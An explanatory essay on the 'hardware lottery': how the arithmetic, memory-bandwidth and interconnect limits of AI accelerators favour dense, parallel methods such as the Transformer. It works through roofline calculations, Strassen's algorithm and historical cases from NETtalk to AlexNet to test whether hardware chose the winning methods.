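# How computing hardware and AI methods shape each other, and what this means for forecasts

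## The parts of an AI chip and the hardware lottery claim

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Companies train and run these networks on accelerators, which are chips that do many simple calculations at once. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a part for video games and which Nvidia now sells mostly for AI. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Accelerators do some kinds of calculation far faster than others. Methods that mostly use the fast kinds are quick to train and easy to try at large scale, but those that need the slow kinds may never get a proper trial. Chip companies also design new accelerators around methods that have already succeeded.

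Researchers disagree about whether today's AI methods succeeded because they are the best anyone could have found or because they happened to suit the chips available. The answer matters for forecasts, because projecting improvements in chips and methods as separate trends will lead to errors if each depends on the other.

### What a chip does when a network learns and when it runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. At every layer of the network, the chip multiplies these lists by a table, or matrix, of weights, then does some operations that take less computation on the result. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Multiplying B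 tokens, each a list of D numbers, by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns takes about 2BDF operations, because each of the B × F numbers in the result needs D multiplications and about D additions. For 1,000 tokens and a matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, that is 128 billion operations. No number in the result depends on any other, so a chip can calculate thousands of them at the same time.

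Some network designs give the chip more to do at once than others. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, processes a text one token after another and keeps a running summary of the earlier ones. It cannot start on a token until it has finished the previous one, which leaves much of a parallel chip idle. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, compares each token directly with the others in a step called attention. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), replacing sequential processing with parallel work made training possible at a new scale.

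Training begins with random weights. The chip runs a batch of text through the network and measures how badly the network predicted each next token. It then works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights. It repeats this with more batches, for weeks or months if the model is large. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. Because the text exists in full before training starts, a Transformer can process every position in it together, and the chip can use a weight for thousands of tokens after loading it once from memory.

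Running a trained model, called inference, has two phases. In prefill, which resembles training, the chip processes the user's whole prompt in parallel. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill and memory limits the speed of decode. During decode, the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every new token, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight.

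*How to Think About TPUs*, part of How To Scale Your Model, estimates how long it takes to read a model's weights from memory. A model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, occupies 400 billion bytes. Split across 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, that is 12.5 billion bytes per chip, which each chip needs about 10 milliseconds to read. The chips must read all the weights to generate each token, so each token takes at least that long, however fast the arithmetic is.

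Serving many users together helps because each read of the weights then produces a token for every user. It doesn't help with the KV cache, the stored results for earlier text that a Transformer rereads to produce each new token, because each conversation has its own. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 13 billion weights. The weights take up 26 gigabytes and the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7, so the caches for four such conversations need about as much memory as the weights. Reasoning models add to the load because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Measurements in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) show that they spend a larger fraction of their time in decode.

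Some design choices also help training but make inference harder. A mixture of experts splits part of a model into many sub-networks (256 in DeepSeek-V3) and uses only a few for each token. Ma and Patterson point out that this lets a model grow a great deal for a modest increase in training cost, but requires more memory and more communication between chips during inference. So a claim that a method "suits the hardware" is incomplete unless it specifies training or inference.

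### The parts of the chip

Most of an accelerator's arithmetic takes place in units that only multiply matrices. In a TPU, this unit is a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers, or 256 by 256 in a newer version, and numbers move through the grid in step. Other units handle everything else, such as adding two lists or taking exponentials, and they are much slower, by a factor of several dozen on one recent TPU. A method gets the chip's advertised speed only to the extent that it can be expressed as matrix multiplication.

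The numbers are stored in main memory, which is separate from the arithmetic units but next to them. Nvidia's published specifications for its current Rubin GPU list 288 gigabytes of main memory with a bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second. The chip can do 4 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 200 in the time it takes to load one byte. A calculation that does fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle. Engineers call a calculation's ratio of operations to bytes its arithmetic intensity. The chip itself also has a small memory, which on TPUs is about 22 times as fast as main memory, but it is far too small to hold a large model.

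Large models need many chips, and the interconnect carries data between them. Rubin's links move 3 trillion bytes per second, less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth. A TPU connects directly to its four or six nearest neighbours, whereas Nvidia lets any GPU in a group reach any other in one hop. The TPU layout is cheaper and extends to more chips, but the GPU layout is better when any chip may need to send data to any other.

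Speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number. Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* lists formats from 32 bits down to 4. Using fewer bits means less data to move and more operations per second, but it introduces rounding errors. Rubin's training speed rises from 4 quadrillion operations per second in BF16 (16 bits) to 17.5 in FP8 (8 bits) and 35 in Nvidia's version of FP4 (4 bits). A method that works with 4-bit numbers can therefore run almost nine times as many operations per second on the same chip as one that needs 16 bits.

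The last part is the software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, and engineers usually tune it to one type of chip. FlashAttention, a family of kernels for the Transformer's attention step, computes the same result as the plain version but divides the work into tiles that fit in on-chip memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that this makes it two to three times as fast, but that the gain depends on the chip. The third version gets extra speed from FP8, which is unavailable on Nvidia's Ampere generation and anything older. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, then reworked the kernel for the newer Blackwell generation, whose parts had improved unevenly. *FlashAttention-4* reports that 16-bit matrix multiplication became 2.25 times as fast between the H100 and Blackwell's B200, while the number of units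 for exponentials and the bandwidth of the on-chip memory stayed the same. Engineers rework the Transformer's kernels in this way for every new chip. A rival method may be slow only because nobody has written such a kernel for it.

### Hooker's argument

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives. The definition includes software, so a missing kernel can put an idea at a disadvantage just as a missing circuit can. An idea that suits the hardware but wins because it is better than the alternatives doesn't meet the definition.

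Much of the essay explains why chip designers, systems programmers and machine-learning researchers had so little to do with one another. Moore's law is the engineer Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. While it held, general-purpose processors improved so fast that a specialised chip could be out of date soon after it appeared, so chip makers had little reason to risk developing one. By Hooker's figures, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. Hardware firms also guarded their designs closely, because a leak could ruin them. Machine-learning researchers could not influence any of this, so they came to treat hardware as fixed and work around it. Hooker regards that as rational, but it meant that few of them asked which ideas the hardware was ruling out. The essay's examples range from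 Charles Babbage's unbuilt computer to the decades before GPUs made neural networks practical.

In Hooker's account, companies turned to specialised chips such as the TPU once general-purpose chips stopped improving so quickly. Hooker cites an estimate that a specialised chip earns back its development cost only if it is used for more than three years. Designers therefore optimise for models with a proven market, and above all for matrix multiplication. This makes established methods cheaper to run but doesn't help unusual ones, and may leave them worse off. Hooker's main example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

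"The Hardware Lottery" makes a good case that specialisation makes it harder to try something different. A researcher whose method runs slowly on existing chips runs smaller experiments, gets weaker results and attracts fewer colleagues to write kernels, and chip companies then see no demand. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers, describe a similar loop on the blog Computer Architecture Today, in which hardware favours certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies build still more specialised chips for them. But the difficulty of trying an idea isn't evidence of whether it is good, and Hooker takes no position on whether capsule networks are the future of computer vision. The essay also describes research influencing chip design. Chip designers had begun to support networks with many of their weights removed, a technique that earlier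 chips handled badly. They did so because researchers widely agreed that the technique worked, and an idea without that agreement is harder to get supported.

### Three claims and a test

People who invoke the hardware lottery often run together three claims of very different strength.

The timing claim is that hardware determines when an idea succeeds. It can hold for a single idea that had to wait for a suitable machine, even if the idea had no rival. The selection claim is that hardware determines which of two ideas succeeds, so the losing idea would have won on other chips. The wrong-winner claim is that hardware has made a worse idea win. Evidence for the timing claim is fairly easy to find, and writers often present it as if it also proved the other two.

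Gschwind, for instance, attributes the Transformer's success at least partly to its efficient use of parallel hardware in training. That could be true even if the Transformer were the best design on any chip. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and asserts that the Transformer learns inefficiently from its data, and that the parallelism of GPUs hides this. Its reason is that the Transformer turns everything into matrix multiplication, at which GPUs excel. This shows that the Transformer suits GPUs, but not that it beat a better method because of them.

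The ranking test separates the selection claim from mere fit. Hardware determined which method won only if a different chip would have changed the ranking of the methods. Suppose methods X and Y can both reach the same quality, and chips A and B cost the same. The table gives invented training times in two imaginary worlds.

| Days of training to reach the same quality | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
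| World 1, method X | 10 | 30 |
| World 1, method Y | 20 | 15 |
| World 2, method X | 10 | 20 |
| World 2, method Y | 40 | 25 |

In World 1, X wins if the shops sell chip A and Y wins if they sell chip B, so the chip determines which method wins. In World 2, X is four times as fast as Y on chip A and only slightly faster on chip B, so X wins on either chip, even though chip A suits it much better. Someone who looked only at how well X suits chip A could not tell the two worlds apart.

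Even the flip in World 1 does not mean that the wrong method won, because X on chip A, at 10 days, is the best pairing in that world. If Y on chip B took 6 days, the industry would have settled on the worse pair. "Better" is also hard to define, since every method has to run on some hardware. One could compare methods by the data they need, the operations they use, or their total cost on the best chip anyone could design for each, and these measures may rank the methods differently. Hooker's definition assumes that one idea can be superior to another apart from the hardware, but does not specify a measure.

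The claim that the available hardware made the wrong method win is hard to prove, mainly because nobody can observe how research would have gone with other chips. Hooker concedes that this counterfactual is hard to model and that there are few data points. Running a losing method on a new chip today doesn't recreate that history, because engineers have spent years tuning the winner's kernels and learning how to train it, and recent chips are already designed to suit it. A fair comparison would require as many years of work on the losing method and a chip designed for it, and nobody is likely to pay for that. Computer Architecture Today also presents the opposite case, that deep learning "won fair and square" because it kept improving with more computing power, an argument that draws on Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". But the claim that deep learning would have won on any hardware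 is hard to prove for the same reason, since it also concerns machines that nobody built.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how hardware and AI methods shape each other. Calculations from a chip's specifications can predict how fast a method would run, even on a chip that does not exist, but not how well the method would learn. Historical cases are mostly evidence about timing, and they have no control group. Running the same methods on different hardware is the ranking test itself, but it is limited to chips that researchers can obtain. Scaling experiments vary the amount of compute instead of the type of chip, and can show whether more of the same hardware is enough to reorder two methods. Designers often explain why they fitted a deployed model to a chip or a chip to a model, which is good evidence of influence but poor evidence about the designs they didn't choose. Surveys of researchers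 and counts of papers can indicate whether access to chips affects what people work on. Evidence of AI's effect on hardware includes reports of AI systems that design chips and write kernels, while trend data show how fast chips and computing capacity have grown. Forecasting models combine these kinds of evidence, but their builders usually assume the link between hardware and methods, so the output cannot confirm that the link exists.

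## Theory: why some methods run fast on a chip and others do not

A chip's published specifications are enough to calculate the best speed a method could reach on it. They also show why two methods that need the same number of operations can differ a hundredfold or more in running time. The slower method may leave the arithmetic units idle most of the time, because numbers arrive too slowly from memory or because the next step needs a result that isn't ready yet.

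### The roofline model

Suppose a calculation does F operations and moves M bytes between main memory and the chip. If the chip can do P operations and move W bytes per second, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least M/W seconds. A well-written program loads the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so the two overlap and the slower one sets the time:

time = max(F/P, M/W)

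Dividing F by this time gives the speed. F/M is the arithmetic intensity, so

attainable speed = min(P, W × arithmetic intensity)

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) introduced this formula as a tool for programmers. On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line with intensity and then goes flat at P, a shape that gives the model its name. The two lines meet at an intensity of P/W, called the ridge point. Memory limits speed below that intensity, and arithmetic limits it above.

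In one of their examples, arithmetic speed grew while memory speed did not, which helped some programs more than others. A computer with AMD's two-core Opteron X2 chips could do 17.6 billion operations and move 15 billion bytes per second, so its ridge point was about 1. The four-core Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed. But AMD had kept the same socket to simplify board design, so the peak memory bandwidth stayed the same and the ridge point rose to 4.4. Only programs with an intensity above 4.4 could benefit fully from the extra arithmetic speed, and those with an intensity of 1 gained nothing.

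The roofline is an upper bound, and badly tuned code falls well short of it. On the Opteron X2, a program with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications could reach at most 8.8 billion operations per second. If its code also failed to issue several operations at once, the limit fell to 2.2 billion, an eighth of the peak.

For a modern accelerator, the ridge point is much higher. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion BF16 operations per second, but according to a footnote in its datasheet (2024), this assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips weights that are zero. Without sparsity, the figure halves to about 989 trillion. The memory moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the ridge point is 989/3.35, or about 295 operations per byte.

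### One vector or many

An 8,000 by 8,000 matrix holds 64 million weights. Multiplying it by a single vector, the list of numbers for one token, takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 128 million operations. In BF16 each weight occupies two bytes, so the chip must also load 128 million bytes, which makes one operation per byte. On an H100 the arithmetic takes 0.13 microseconds and the loading takes 38 microseconds, so the calculation uses about a third of one per cent of the chip's arithmetic speed.

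With more vectors, the chip loads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so the intensity rises almost in proportion to the number of vectors. A hundred vectors take 39 microseconds, hardly longer than one. Moving the vectors and results also uses some bandwidth, so arithmetic becomes the slower part at about 320 vectors for this matrix, instead of 295. A thousand vectors take 129 microseconds, 3.4 times as long as one.

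The table repeats the calculation for other number formats and for Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia is producing in 2026. It counts only the bytes of the weights.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Share of peak used by one vector | Vectors needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 295 | 0.34% | 295 |
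| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 591 | 0.34% | 295 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 208 | 0.48% | 208 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 911 | 0.22% | 456 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 1,823 | 0.22% | 456 |

In BF16, Rubin has about four times the H100's arithmetic speed and 5.7 times its bandwidth, so its arithmetic units are easier to keep busy. In FP8, its arithmetic is almost nine times as fast as the H100's, so it needs 1.5 times as many vectors to keep those units busy. Processing a single vector leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, but it still takes half as long with 8-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

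Given these numbers, the two phases of inference have different limits. In prefill, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each weight matrix 1,000 vectors at once, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, each conversation supplies only one vector per step, so even a batch of 100 conversations stays below the H100's ridge point, where memory bandwidth limits the speed. A mixture of experts in which each token uses 8 of 256 sub-networks needs a batch 32 times as large to give each sub-network as many vectors as an ordinary layer would get.

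Companies can't keep adding conversations indefinitely, because each one needs its own KV cache. Patel and Singh calculate that the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 3 needs 16 gigabytes for its weights, plus 0.54 gigabytes of cache for a text of about 4,000 tokens or 17.2 for one of about 128,000. After the weights are loaded, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for at most 119 of the shorter conversations or three of the longer ones, both well short of 295. The chip also has to read every cache at every step and does only a few operations with each number, so attention stays below the ridge point during decode however many users there are. Spreading the model over several chips makes room for more conversations, but the links between chips then become another limit.

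Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh estimate that one 64-bit read from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Their estimates are for a manufacturing process of about 45 nanometres, several generations old, and are probably too high for an H100. At those rates, reading 3.35 trillion bytes per second would take between 540 and 1,090 watts, and Nvidia rates the entire H100 at no more than 700. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but there is less doubt that moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year research agenda from universities and chip companies, states that computers now use more energy to move data than to compute with it. Using each weight for many vectors spreads the energy of loading it over more computation,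 just as it spreads the loading time.

### Steps that have to wait

The roofline formula assumes that the chip always has enough independent work to fill its arithmetic units. Williams and colleagues tested it on four scientific programs for which this was true. It isn't true of an LSTM. In simplified form, its running summary of the text after token t is

h(t) = f(A·x(t) + U·h(t−1))

where x(t) is the vector for token t, A and U are weight matrices, and f is a function that bends the result so that it isn't just a weighted sum. During training, the chip can compute A·x(t) for all tokens at once, but it can't compute U·h(t−1) until it has the previous summary.

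If U is the 8,000 by 8,000 matrix and the text has 1,000 tokens, an H100 running the LSTM has to multiply U by 1,000 vectors one after another. At 38 microseconds each, that takes 38 milliseconds. A Transformer layer with a matrix of the same size multiplies it by all 1,000 vectors together in 0.13 milliseconds. Both do 128 billion operations, but the LSTM takes almost 300 times as long.

Engineers can recover much of this loss. If a chip processes about 320 texts side by side, each step of the LSTM has enough vectors to reach the ridge point. But 1,000 chips splitting a batch would need 320,000 texts at once, and beyond some batch size, extra texts do little to speed up learning. If U is small enough, a kernel can also keep it in on-chip memory instead of reloading it, though the steps still have to run in order. A third option is to remove the function f around the summary. Each update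 is then only a multiplication and an addition, so the chip can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 tokens instead of 1,000 steps. Removing f also restricts the kind of update the network can make, and speed calculations don't show whether the network learns worse as a result.

A Transformer avoids the wait during training by doing extra operations. Attention compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that work, whereas an LSTM's work only doubles. For a long enough text, the Transformer does far more arithmetic but can still finish first because the chip can do that arithmetic in parallel.

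The Transformer loses this advantage during decode. The LSTM may even run faster, because its summary stays the same size while the Transformer's KV cache grows with every token. A chip used mainly for training could therefore suit a different design from a chip used mainly for serving long conversations.

Amdahl's law describes what happens when only part of a program gets faster. If a fraction p of the running time speeds up by a factor s, the whole program speeds up by

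1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 5% of a program can't run in parallel, no number of processors makes it more than 20 times as fast. The same kind of limit applies to a chip that speeds up only one kind of operation. In a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Compression Trinity*, Mozaffari (2026) measured where the time goes when a single H100 trains the 8-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3.1. Layers that only multiply by weight matrices took 51.8% of the time. Making those layers ten times as fast would speed up training by a factor of 1.9, and making them infinitely fast would speed it up by a factor of only 2.1. The test used batches of just four texts of 1,024 tokens, and the shares would differ in a large training run. Still, as designers speed up matrix multiplication, other operations take a larger share of the time, and a method that relies on them gains little from each new chip.

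### Fewer operations can take more time

An algorithm's operation count, the usual basis for comparing algorithms on paper, can be a poor guide to its running time. Matrix multiplication itself is an example.

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) describes how Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum and instead found a method that needs seven. The method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so it can be applied again to multiply the blocks. Applying it twice reduces the multiplications for two 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49. With repeated application, the number of operations for n×n matrices grows as about n^2.81 instead of n^3.

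However, Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions of blocks, while the ordinary method needs four. To add two blocks in BF16, the chip loads two numbers and writes one back for each operation, moving six bytes. This gives an intensity of one-sixth of an operation per byte, far below the ridge point.

An H100 running at peak speed takes about 1.04 milliseconds to multiply two 8,000 by 8,000 matrices the ordinary way. One round of Strassen's method cuts the multiplication time by an eighth, or 0.13 milliseconds, but its additions take 0.52 milliseconds if they all go through main memory. Strassen's method is then slower by more than a third, even though it uses fewer operations. Under these assumptions, one round saves time only when the matrices have more than about 32,000 rows and columns. A kernel that did the additions while it loaded the blocks for multiplication would lower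 that threshold.

The balance is better on ordinary processors. A contributor to *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, a programming forum discussion, notes that one or two rounds can speed up large products. But the contributor doubts that any commonly used library ever adopted the method, because it needs extra storage, works less well for tall or wide matrices and gives weaker guarantees against rounding errors. Rounding is an even bigger concern for AI chips, which reach their highest speeds with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

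Later algorithms lowered the exponent much further, to about 2.371 by 2026. In October of that year, an OpenAI model proved that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a second OpenAI proof, dated November 24, that no exact algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4.

Neither proof has made any chip faster. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger without limit, but it leaves out the constant factor. For n = 8,000, n^2.25 is about 850 times smaller than n^3, so an algorithm with a constant factor more than 850 times that of the ordinary method would need more operations. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October proofs, notes that the original argument doesn't construct an algorithm and gives no matrix size at which one would be competitive.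 *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, but *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the assessment that nobody had yet found a case where the approach is faster in practice. Earlier record-holding algorithms had the same problem, and *Will Strassen's Matrix Mult Alg ever be practical?* (2022), a post on a complexity theory blog, predicted that their large constants would keep them from ever being useful.

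Memory would limit the gain even if the constant were small. An H100 would still have to read two 8,000 by 8,000 matrices and write a third, which takes 0.11 milliseconds. An algorithm that cut the arithmetic by a factor of 850 would therefore run at most nine times as fast.

### From speed to the choice of method

These limits all favour methods that are dense, regular and parallel. Such methods use each number many times after loading it, read memory in long unbroken stretches, and have few steps that depend on the results of others. When a new chip increases arithmetic speed more than bandwidth, these methods speed up the most.

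Changing the chip can reverse which of two methods is faster. In a hypothetical example, method Y reaches some level of quality with 1 trillion operations at an intensity of 1, while method X needs 4 trillion operations at an intensity of 1,000. On the Opteron X2 system, Y takes 67 seconds and X takes 227. On an H100, Y takes 0.3 seconds and X takes 0.004. The ranking test requires this kind of reversal, so the theory shows that hardware could determine which method wins. It doesn't show that this has happened in any real case. That would take a real method Y that reaches the same quality with far fewer operations but performs few operations per byte, and specification sheets can't show whether such a method exists.

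Researchers still have to train a method to find out how well it learns. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, looked for the best small language model for Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. They could estimate a design's speed from the roofline formula, but to predict its quality they trained 170 models on 10 billion tokens each and fitted a curve to the results. The design they chose ran as fast on the Orin as the existing model Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 19% lower.

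Removing weights in a pattern that a chip can speed up can reduce a model's quality more than removing them irregularly. Removing half of a network's weights halves the operations, but a GPU can make little use of the saving if the remaining weights are scattered irregularly. The H100's sparsity mode works only if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Mozaffari's thesis compares the two patterns on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2, with the remaining weights stored in 4 bits. The original model averaged 54.6% on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average fell to 52.4% with the irregular pattern and to 48.0% with the pattern the chip can speed up.

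## Historical cases: neural networks before and after graphics chips

Neural networks are the usual example of a good method held back by the lack of a suitable chip. By the late 1980s researchers had most of the ideas they needed, including backpropagation, the layer-by-layer backward calculation still used in training. They also had convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image and so need far fewer weights than a network that connects everything to everything. Hooker dates the first combination of the two to 1989, but most of the field took deep networks seriously only after 2012. Hooker calls the years in between "the lost decades" and blames them largely on ordinary processors, which are bad at matrix multiplication.

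Papers from the period support much of this account, but they also show that neural networks remained marginal even though machines well suited to them existed in the 1980s.

### Training networks in the 1980s

A common speed test was NETtalk, a small network that learned to pronounce English text. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, used a version with 13,826 connections and 12,022 training examples, and listed how many connections per second various computers could process. A Sun 3/75 workstation processed 10,000, so one pass through the examples would take 4.6 hours, and the ten passes needed to learn the task would take about two days. A Convex C-1, a small supercomputer, was 180 times as fast and would finish in 15 minutes. But when Witbrock trained networks on a Convex to recognise spoken digits, a typical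 run took about a week. Continuous speech seemed to need a machine several orders of magnitude faster.

IBM's experimental GF11 had 566 processors that all carried out the same instruction at once on different data, much as the parts of a GPU do. Only 356 of them worked reliably at the time, but the machine still processed 901 million connections per second, 500 times the Convex's rate. Witbrock and Zagha warn that it may not have learned 500 times as fast, because their program changed the weights only once per pass through the training data, and ten passes are enough for NETtalk only if the weights change far more often. They estimated that with an update every 512 examples, 512 processors would reach about 180 million connections per second.

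Hooker lists the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from the company Thinking Machines, among machines designed for the programming languages Lisp and Prolog and poorly suited to neural networks. Yet Blelloch and Rosenberg's *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987) describes NETtalk running on it at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer, with room for networks of up to 16 million connections. Communication between processors limited the speed more than arithmetic did. Brown, in *Neural Network Implementation Approaches for the Connection Machine*, ran Hopfield networks, which store and recall patterns, at six sizes. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, later reported 40 million weight updates per second on the machine's second version, though they extrapolated this from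 a machine with a sixteenth of the full number of processors. They worked at Thinking Machines, which had a commercial interest in the results, and they called the CM-2 general purpose. Users could program it in C and Fortran as well as Lisp.

Speed figures from this period are rough. Witbrock and Zagha put DEC's 8600 at 60,000 connections per second, while Zhang and colleagues put it at 2 million, partly because people counted connections differently. Even so, Hooker's description of the Connection Machine is hard to defend. The machine had weaknesses, such as one floating-point unit for every 32 processors in the CM-2, but it trained neural networks faster than most computers of its day. Its trouble was commercial, and by Hooker's own account its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

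### Neural chips without a mass market

Several companies tried to sell chips made specifically for neural networks. SIGARCH's Computer Architecture Today lists products from Intel, IBM, Siemens and Philips, along with CNAPS from a smaller firm, Adaptive Solutions. Intel's ETANN, released in 1989, was an analog chip, which represented numbers as continuous electrical quantities instead of bits. According to WikiChip, it had 64 neurons and 10,240 synapses, each holding one weight. A single chip could not hold even NETtalk, a small test network with 13,826 weights.

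These chips found some customers, and WikiChip describes ETANN as a commercial success of sorts, but they didn't find a mass market. Hooker attributes this to the cost of custom silicon and the lack of consumer demand. A company without a large market could not afford to keep redesigning its chip to stay ahead of ordinary processors. Small firms also often had access only to older manufacturing processes, which made staying ahead even harder.

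Graphics chips had a market because people who played video games bought a faster one every year or two. The chips were designed to draw scenes, which, like running a neural network, involves doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Until 2007, using them for anything else meant rewriting an algorithm as a series of drawing operations, and early attempts to run neural networks this way gave only modest speed-ups. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its chips in a language similar to C. Suitable chips had therefore been on sale for some years before researchers had a convenient way to use them.

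### Three results on graphics cards

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared the speed of Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics card with that of a dual-core processor on two methods that learn from unlabelled images. One was the deep belief network, a neural network that learns one layer at a time. The card was 12.9 times as fast for a layer with about 590,000 weights and 72.6 times as fast for one with 45 million, where it cut the time to process a million examples from 35 hours to 29 minutes. It was only about ten times as fast when each group of units was connected to only a small patch of the image, because the work then consisted of many small matrices instead of a few large ones. They estimated that the card would cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The deep belief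 networks they found in recent papers had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights.

The other method was sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. Here the card was only 5 to 15 times as fast. Raina and colleagues also had to invent a more parallel algorithm to reach that speed, and they compared it with Matlab code for the old algorithm, so part of the gain came from the algorithm, not the chip. The card therefore seems to have favoured neural networks over sparse coding, which is the kind of uneven effect a hardware lottery depends on. But the experiment measured only running time, so it doesn't show which method learned better on either chip.

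Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, measured accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained plain networks with no convolution. The best had 12.1 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, a difference of four digits. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so the same run would have taken around six months without the card. The result was striking mainly because the method was so old. The network used random starting weights and the activation function (the function a neuron applies to its summed inputs) from a 1998 paper. The main addition was a supply of slightly distorted copies of the training images, with new ones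 in every pass.

ImageNet was a much harder test. In its annual contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. The 2012 winner, now usually called AlexNet, had 60 million weights in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training it took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. For 15.3% of the test images, a variant of the network did not include the right category in its top five guesses, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

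The cards also affected the network's design. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each held half of the neurons, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. A single-card network that had about as many weights, but looked for half as many patterns in four of its five convolutional layers, had a five-guess error 1.2 percentage points higher. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected faster GPUs and more data alone to improve the results.

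### The 16,000-core network and its successor

Hooker illustrates the jump in efficiency with two papers. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) trained a network on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using only ordinary processors. Nobody labelled the frames, but some neurons came to respond mostly to faces, human bodies or cats. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment on servers with graphics cards and then tried a larger network. The percentages in the table show how well the best single neuron separated each kind of image from others. Always answering "no" would score about 65%.

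| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues | Coates and colleagues, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processor cores | 16,000 | 24 | 128 |
| Graphics cards | none | up to 12 | up to 64 |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | about 2 days | about 3 days |
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
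| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Hooker's first figure, 16,000 processor cores, is correct, but the second, "two CPU cores and four GPUs", is wrong. Coates and colleagues used three servers, each with two four-core processors and four graphics cards. Hooker seems to have described only one server and mistaken processors for cores. Even so, going from 1,000 machines to 3 is an enormous reduction.

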